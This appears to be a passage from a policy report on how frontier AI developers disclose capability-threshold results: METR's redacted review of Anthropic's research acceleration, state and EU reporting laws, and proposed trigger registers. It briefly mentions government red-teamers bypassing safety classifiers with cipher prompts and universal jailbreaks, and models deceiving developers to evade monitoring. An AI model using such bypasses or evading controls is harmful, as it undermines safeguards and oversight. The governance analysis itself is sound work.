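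OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

The reply explains why a first attempt might be modest, but not why it should be narrower than the pledge Altman had made two months earlier. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded that they did not meet that pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

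Approved lists limit some assessments less than others. METR can learn a great deal about how often a model misbehaved during one training run from the records of that run, without reading anyone's messages. To find out whether OpenAI has overlooked or played down evidence that a trigger was met, a reviewer would need to talk to people the company had not chosen. Apollo's published terms at least allow it to say where it could not look. If Apollo's team started work when OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months will end in March 2027.

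## Anthropic's AI research threshold and METR's redacted assessment

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it had not yet met its threshold for automating AI research, and in November it announced that it had. In the meantime METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

### What counts as crossing the threshold

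Anthropic watches the speed of its own research because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. Under its policy, either of two situations would meet the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion a year would qualify.

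The other situation, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", can occur without a model replacing anyone. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, rather than factors such as more staff or more computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

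Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for an "effective scaleup" of 9 (3 × 3). A year at double the rate would therefore bring a scaleup of about 81 (9 × 9), not 18. At *a* times the normal rate, the yearly scaleup in this example is 9 to the power *a*.

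Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, which better coding tools don't supply. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress grows with the square root of researchers' output when computing power is fixed. Doubling their output would then speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.41, and doubling the rate of progress would require four times the output.

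This limits what outsiders can infer from Anthropic's published productivity figures. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, the figure would not show that the threshold had been met.

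### What Anthropic told the public

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), the company also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models did so well on them that the tests no longer registered improvements.

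The private version, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

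The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But in Anthropic's example, that gap is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold scale-up, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Readers of the public report would have concluded that the trigger was "not met", when the private text was closer to "not ruled out".

In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that, according to the same review, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. The fault was therefore mainly in how Anthropic described its uncertainty.

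Later public estimates rose from at least 1.5 times the past rate in September to METR's 1.9 times in November. The table converts each estimate into the yearly scale-up it would imply in the company's example. The last column is only a rough guide because the conversion assumes that a steady rise in benchmark scores corresponds to a steady multiplication of effective scale.

| Where the estimate appeared | Rate of progress compared with the past | Yearly scale-up in Anthropic's example |
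|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | At least 27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | 42 |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 65 (27 to 470) |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

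METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR's access to information was limited even before the redactions. In the report, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, METR says that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

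METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The 1.9 in the table comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

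An Associated Press report on Scripps News mentions disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team, and Brinsa attributes the main conclusion to most of the staff who worked on the assessment. METR also said it might be wrong because the index covers tasks that a computer can mark, and messier work may be improving more slowly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes another METR concern, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison.

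METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and did little research entirely by itself. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated that they worked about twelve times as fast as they would without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

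### The models the public could not see

METR's estimate was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included newer models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames METR used. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September, and Model 4 in September–October.

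Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any publicly available model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. That argument no longer fitted the data once METR added the internal models.

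Outsiders could not test the newest models, and the released models gave them a misleading trend. A few extra data points can substantially change a trend that is only a year old. This also makes the estimate of 1.9 fragile, since it depends partly on three recent models whose scores nobody outside the company can reproduce.

### What METR had to leave out

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version opens with a statement summarizing the redactions. METR writes there that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

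METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public version includes the benchmark trend, the overall estimates and the general findings from interviews and surveys. Zinner notes that METR's list of withheld material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR saw and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Rodriguez adds that most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure is missing. According to METR, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

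METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress within twelve months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Outside specialists might have noticed something METR missed, but the bottleneck analysis was redacted, so they had no data to work with.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive. He added that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

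This is a good reason to hide a training method or an analysis of which research bottlenecks matter most, but a weaker reason to hide how much faster Anthropic expects its next models to improve. A rival could learn from that number that it was behind, but not how to catch up. Readers also have some reason to trust METR's judgement, because it published a conclusion that the redacted evidence supported and that Anthropic had understated in August. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

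### Had the threshold been crossed?

On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. She based this on METR's public report and the wording of Anthropic's policy. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, and was giving her own opinion, not METR's.

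Her reading is reasonable, but METR's two headline figures do not settle the question even if both are accurate. Suppose Anthropic used to make 100 units of progress a year and now makes 200, and AI accounts for 80 of the extra 100. Without AI, it would now make 120 units a year, so its current progress is twice the old rate but only 1.67 times the rate without AI. If AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, progress would have to reach about 267 units a year to be double what it would be without AI.

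Anthropic's policy mentions comparisons with both the fastest past rate and the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Cotra's summary of the rule uses the past rate. If the expected rate includes improvements from other recent causes, as in the example, the threshold is harder to meet. If the expected rate only continues the old trend, METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. Two people with the same data and the same published rule could therefore disagree about whether the trigger has been met.

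Anthropic could declare the threshold met without settling this, because the policy also lets it act on what it expects. Its position changed quickly in the documents it filed before selling shares. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

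McCandlish replied to METR on 5 November that he agreed with many of its conclusions, but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" on Anthropic's own analysis and its position under the policy. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

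The next day, a further amendment to the share-sale filing stated that Anthropic had formally determined that it met the threshold. Anthropic based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

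A benchmark can show that a model is better only after the research that improved it is finished, so a company that waits for benchmarks may respond months too late. Acting on a forecast can avoid this delay, but a forecast is much harder to check than a test result. The filing does not identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

The determination also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic must commission a full external review, because that duty depends on Anthropic concluding that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and it has not named one. However, Anthropic's separate plan for the threshold promises outside review of the relevant Risk Reports, so it would be sensible to treat the review as compulsory from now on.

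### What Anthropic did about it

Anthropic's plan for the threshold does not include a pause. The company promises ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and internal testers who are better at defeating its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes. It also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems.

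Outsiders would have trouble seeing most of this. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends, but does not promise, stricter protections across the industry once the threshold is met. These include a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access could not greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe.

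On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced more expensive measures. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed starting to train its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. The company had also paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. It would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that advanced the frontier to help with research on future models, except for safety work.

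Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January. These measures show that Anthropic was willing to slow down, which is valuable. They may well have responded to the same acceleration that met the threshold, but the policy did not require them.

### What readers could check

The five-part division separates what the public could examine by December 2026 from what it had to take on trust.

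| | What a reader could check | What a reader had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The published conditions and the worked example | How Anthropic would measure "aggregate capabilities" and the expected rate |
| Indicator | METR's estimates and their range; trends among released models | Scores for internal models; most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Determination | "Met" for Anthropic's expected progress; "not met" for Mythos 5.2 | Whether the forecasts justified the change |
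| Action | Whether Anthropic released a new frontier model | Internal logging, the training delay and the 14-day wait |
| Reasons | Anthropic's short explanation and METR's public argument | The forecasts, the bottleneck analysis and most of the case for the 80 per cent figure |

A reader could use this material to find problems, including the gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts in August. That gap became visible only because METR had read both versions and was free to describe the difference. But METR's high-level conclusions did not include enough information for a second reviewer to repeat its analysis. Rodriguez reports that METR acknowledged the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

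### How people reacted

Journalists reported the redactions along with the main number. Infobae wrote that Anthropic had hidden most of the key evidence, and Bot Mutiny put the redactions in its headline. The Associated Press reported METR's finding that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The redaction summary statement worked in one important respect, because readers of ordinary news stories learned that the evidence was incomplete.

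Investors were an especially important audience because Anthropic was preparing for what the Associated Press said could be the largest initial public offering ever. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic reported the formal determination and warned that it might lose sight of parts of its own work as AI did more of it, but investors, like everyone else, did not get the forecasts. They could weigh the warning against the commercial appeal of a company whose products were improving twice as fast.

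Amodei asked Congress to require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who would hold this power, and that large companies would end up writing the rules to keep out smaller ones.

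Mowshowitz wanted Congress to look at the evidence first. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that heavy redaction might have been a condition of it. But he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, so that legislators could read METR's full report and learn whatever else Anthropic knew.

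## Reports to regulators that the public does not see

A developer can report on its commitments to a government instead of the public. It gives officials unpublished evidence, and they check whether that evidence matches its public statements. They may be able to fine the developer if the two don't match or if it has skipped a protection it promised. A government can also make this reporting compulsory, whereas a private reviewer usually needs the developer's consent.

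METR could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed in August 2026 only because Anthropic let it read both. An official with a legal right to read both versions could make the same comparison at a company that had never invited a reviewer. Laws in California, New York and Illinois provide only part of this access, because officials there mostly receive summaries that the developer writes.

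### California's two sets of documents

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as a disclosure and transparency law. SB 53 covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legal text, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds, how they test for them and how they apply protections.

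A developer must also follow its framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable as long as it stays in the document. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the change and explain why it was made, so readers could spend a month relying on a rule the company has already replaced.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Internal use does not require one, because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to someone outside the company.

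The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

California legislators originally planned to make these internal assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the decision to keep them confidential among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

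SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It does not have to send that text to the state, so an official who suspects that a redaction hides a bad test result would normally have only the company's description of what was removed. The retained text would be more useful if a case later reached court, because investigators could then compare it with the published version.

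Employees can tell officials what a summary leaves out. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, and an engineer elsewhere in the company must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

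From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the serious incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Neither report has to cover the quarterly summaries, so even legislators may not learn how many internal models caused concern.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

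The European Union gives officials a fuller record. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the Code gives its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the risk assessment, the protections, and any use of the model to build or test other models. The developer publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its protections.

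Developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them began a year after the duties. The reporting duties centre on models that a developer places on the European market, so they may not cover a model that never leaves the company.

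New York based its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the Californian law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The two laws differ mostly in supervision. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the internal-use summaries, must agree to any change in their schedule, and may pass them to other government bodies. Developers pay the office's costs.

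Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference between their laws. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied with their frameworks and the other disclosure rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

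The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a private auditor see the unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also get the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The auditor can therefore see more than the officials who enforce the law.

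Because developers must follow their frameworks, the Illinois auditor could question a determination if the developer ignored the tests its framework promised. That goes further than Anthropic's yearly procedural check, which does not review substance. However, the law does not require the auditor to disclose whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material, which a redaction summary statement would do.

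| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | Duties under the Act from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What the public gets | Framework; transparency report at each release | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Framework; transparency report at each release | Framework; transparency report at each release; redacted audit report |
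| What only officials get | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Full framework and model reports | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

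### Must a developer announce that it has crossed a threshold?

None of these four regimes expressly requires a developer to tell the public that a model has crossed one of the developer's own capability thresholds. The three state laws come closest, because they require a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment results when it releases a model. A summary that left out a crossed threshold would probably be misleading, but developers may redact these summaries.

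The gap is wider for internal models. Suppose a developer in California starts using a model internally in January, finds in February that it has crossed a threshold, and releases it in September. The Office of Emergency Services might get a summary by the end of March. The developer would not have to publish a report until September, and would never have to publish one if it kept the model internal.

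Crossing a threshold does not count as a serious incident either. The states' definition requires actual harm, so it does not cover a model that could help someone build a weapon but has not done so. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Some thresholds may fall outside the state laws. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research concerns the speed of progress, which is not on that list. A company could argue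 that a model had crossed this threshold without posing a catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

The laws make it risky to tell the public and the state different things, because they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company privately told officials that it could not rule out a capability and then announced "not met", it would have trouble qualifying for that exception. A company that said nothing publicly would not face this risk, because it would have made no statement to challenge.

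A developer that sells shares to the public has a separate duty to tell investors about important risks, and anyone can read its filings. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in such a filing that it had met its research threshold. Securities law can therefore make public a trigger status that AI law allows to remain confidential. But it requires disclosure only of information that matters to investors. A threshold for biological weapons might matter a great deal to the public and hardly affect the share price, and a developer that does not sell shares to the public may never have to make such a filing.

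### What to report about internal models

SB 53 does not specify what a quarterly summary must contain, so a developer could comply with a few uninformative paragraphs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for developers to answer about the capabilities, uses, protections and governance of their internal models. The list covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too.

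They would start with four of the questions, which they think are valuable and cheap to answer:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How, broadly, do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
3. What protections are in place?
4. What share of changes to the process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

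The second question comes closest to covering trigger status, but a developer could answer it by saying that its internal model is "substantially better at cyber-offence" without mentioning that the model has crossed a threshold. Reporting the status too would take little extra work, since the developer has to determine it anyway under its own framework.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a general report for the public and a more detailed, private one for regulators or trusted reviewers. For example, the public might learn that a company uses its models to write training code, while regulators learn which parts of the process the models control and how long they work unsupervised. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. Early reports matter because a model can change a great deal in 90 days, but the company would have to decide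 what counts as a significant change.

The proposal lets developers choose what goes into each version until the risks of disclosure are clearer. It also doesn't ensure that reports are accurate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody else can check, but they think developers have only a weak incentive to mislead because their published frameworks could later be used against them. This seems optimistic for a trigger that would force an expensive delay. The written record deters a false report only if someone eventually obtains the evidence that contradicts it.

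### Government testing and the White House accord

Officials who run their own tests depend less on what a developer writes. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models and safeguards with developers' cooperation. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways past these filters, including requests written in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

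That exercise checked the promised protections more than the trigger. Government testers can also check the trigger, and in classified fields such as nuclear weapons they may be the only people who can. If they gave the developer only the overall result, the government would know more about the indicator than the company did. The public would depend on both to release even the status.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies should share information they cannot publish with their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could share before a large training run, including the expected dates, computing power and capability level, and whether the model is likely to approach a risk threshold.

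Officials could check these figures against one another, because a model's capability depends roughly on the computing power and data that go into it. A company that planned its largest training run yet but forecast no gain in capability would need to explain the mismatch. Belfield suggests that a company could publicly confirm that its security meets its commitments and give the details only to the government. He also thinks that sharing commercial secrets with a government should not raise the competition-law concerns that sharing them privately with rivals would.

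Like these arrangements, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 depends on the company's cooperation. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who answered to the government could usefully check a determination, but the accord is not legally enforceable. A company that refused to give its auditor a document would not be breaking the law, only its promise, whereas in Illinois, from 2028, it would risk a lawsuit.

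### Whether officials will act

Regulators need specialists to notice that a test was too easy or that a summary leaves the main question unanswered. In California, the reports go to an agency that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. SB 53 requires the agency to review reports of serious incidents but does not expressly require it to review the internal-use summaries. New York's office has a better chance of hiring specialists because developers fund it and its parent department already supervises banks and insurers.

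The state laws also give officials few powers over a model. They do not authorise an agency to stop an internal deployment because a threshold has been crossed. The main sanction is a fine, which only the Attorney General can seek. It would take 40 maximum fines in California, or 14 in New York, to offset the $40 million that the developer in the earlier example saved by breaking its promise. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million.

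A small fine can still matter because the state has to sue for it, and a lawsuit would normally make the breach public. If exposure costs the same developer $100 million in business, a lawsuit with a $1 million fine costs it $101 million. The developer would then keep its promise if it thought the chance of being sued was above about 40 per cent. Most of the deterrent comes from the loss of secrecy, so a regulator that always settled quietly would give up most of its power to deter.

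Officials may also be unwilling to act. State officials may fear that the developer will move elsewhere, and a national government may be a customer of the developer or may want it to stay ahead of foreign rivals. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so such a contract could limit what California can require.

Voters can't easily tell whether any of this is happening. If a year passes without a lawsuit, perhaps no model came near a threshold, perhaps officials privately persuaded a company to add protections, or perhaps nobody read the summaries. Bank supervision is also confidential, and the public learned how slowly Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had acted only from a review published after the bank failed. The state AI laws do not require a comparable review when a regulator misses a warning.

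By December 2026, there was little enforcement history to judge. California's Attorney General had been able to seek penalties for less than a year, the European Commission had held its main powers for about four months, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect. Charnock and colleagues base their argument for honest reporting on what regulators might do with a misleading record in future, not on any case regulators had already brought.

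The main argument for confidentiality is that developers will be more candid. A company might tell an official that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability weeks before it would risk press coverage by saying so publicly. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that pressure to publish can discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. They also cite other work suggesting that confidential reviews are more open and collaborative. California's legislature also found that publishing internal-use assessments could threaten public safety.

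How much good candid reports do depends on the response to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers have serious doubts about 20 models. If they must report publicly, they disclose their doubts about 8, and public pressure leads to better protections for 4. If they report privately, they disclose their doubts about 16. Private reporting would do more good than public reporting only if officials secured better protections for more than 4 of those 16 models.

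Confidentiality spares a developer public embarrassment but not legal risk. A report that shows the developer breached its own framework could become evidence in a lawsuit, so company lawyers will still read it carefully before it goes out. Regulators could encourage candour by treating prompt admissions leniently and concealed breaches severely, but they would need to find some concealed breaches for the threat to be credible.

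The split between public and private reports could change. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". From 2027, the regulator could use that power to propose that developers publish their trigger status while the evidence stays confidential.

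## Status-only, pooled, delayed and cryptographic disclosure

A developer that keeps its evidence private can still publish something more useful than a promise. It can announce only the trigger's status, let a third party publish its results pooled with those of other developers, publish after a delay, or publish a mathematical proof about the evidence it withholds.

### A register of trigger status

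Status-only disclosure means publishing whether a trigger has been met without the evidence for it. One way to do this would be a standing public register with an entry for every threshold and every model, including models that a developer uses only internally. These three entries are invented:

| Model | Threshold | Status | Date | Decided by | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 7 (released) | Helping novices make known biological weapons | Met | 3 March | Chief executive | None needed |
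| Model 8 (internal) | Helping novices make known biological weapons | Not ruled out | 20 May | Chief executive | 20 August |
| Model 8 (internal) | Automating AI research | Not met | 20 May | Head of safety | 20 August |

The developer supplies its determinations but keeps the scores confidential. Because every threshold needs an entry, omissions are easy to see, and a developer cannot announce only the results it likes. The date and name let critics question a particular decision and a particular person. A review date stops a developer from leaving a model at "not ruled out" for years without reassessing it.

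The register would strengthen audience costs because everyone could see when a promise applies. In the earlier example, a developer saved $40 million by breaking its promise and lost $100 million if caught. If the register lists the trigger as met and outsiders have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the missing protection, the expected loss from breaking the promise is $90 million. That exceeds the $40 million saving, so the developer keeps its promise.

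However, the developer could falsely enter "not met", which would cut the expected cost back to $9 million, the same as with a hidden trigger. A dated false entry naming an executive would be harder to excuse than a vague statement, but probably not enough to deter this developer. The register does much more to discourage skipping a protection after an honest determination than to prevent a false determination.

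Status-only disclosure also gives outsiders little to check. A "not met" after a large trial looks the same as one after three easy questions. Britain's published terrorism threat level has a similar weakness. Readers could still look for inconsistencies, such as a developer that enters "met" for one model and "not met" for its stronger successor, or a status that improves a week before a launch. Extra columns for the number of tests and the version of the rule would help and reveal almost nothing to competitors or criminals.

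OpenAI's August announcement about Astra and Anthropic's November share-sale filing contained most of the information such an entry would need. But both were one-off disclosures, and neither company promised to report every threshold in the same form on a fixed schedule.

### Pooled results

An evaluator that has tested several developers' models can publish pooled results without naming the developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) did this with two years of government tests. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the tests covered more than 30 models. Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* says that the report does not name the models, and that success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from 10 to 50 per cent in a year.

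The UK AI Security Institute wrote its own private biology questions, on which people with PhDs in the subject score 40 to 50 per cent on average. It first tested a model that beat them in 2024, and it says the leading models have since far surpassed that level. The public can learn a good deal about the field from these results, which come from a tester that does not sell the models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the Institute also uses its findings in its regular work with AI companies and national security partners, so people who can fix a problem may learn more than the public does.

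Pooling does little to hold any one company to its promise. For example, a tester might examine one model from each of three developers against a trigger score of 60 per cent. Developer A's model scores 80, B's scores 30 and C's scores 40. The tester publishes the average, 50, and reports that one of the three models has met the trigger. The public learns that the capability exists and that one of the developers should have put protections in place, but each developer can suggest that it was one of the others.

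Suppose the tester also reports that the protections are missing. If the public divides its $100 million penalty equally, each developer loses about $33 million. A saved $40 million by breaking its promise, so it still gains about $7 million, while B and C are penalized for something they did not do. If B had already broken a promise of its own and the tester reported only that "at least one" developer was in breach, A's breach might not add to the blame.

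The count is more useful to the developers. Developer A knows that it has met the trigger, so it can infer from "one in three" that the other two have not. Anthropic's promise to delay development depends partly on whether its competitors are close behind, which it often cannot tell. A pooled count of trigger status could give it some of that information without identifying the others.

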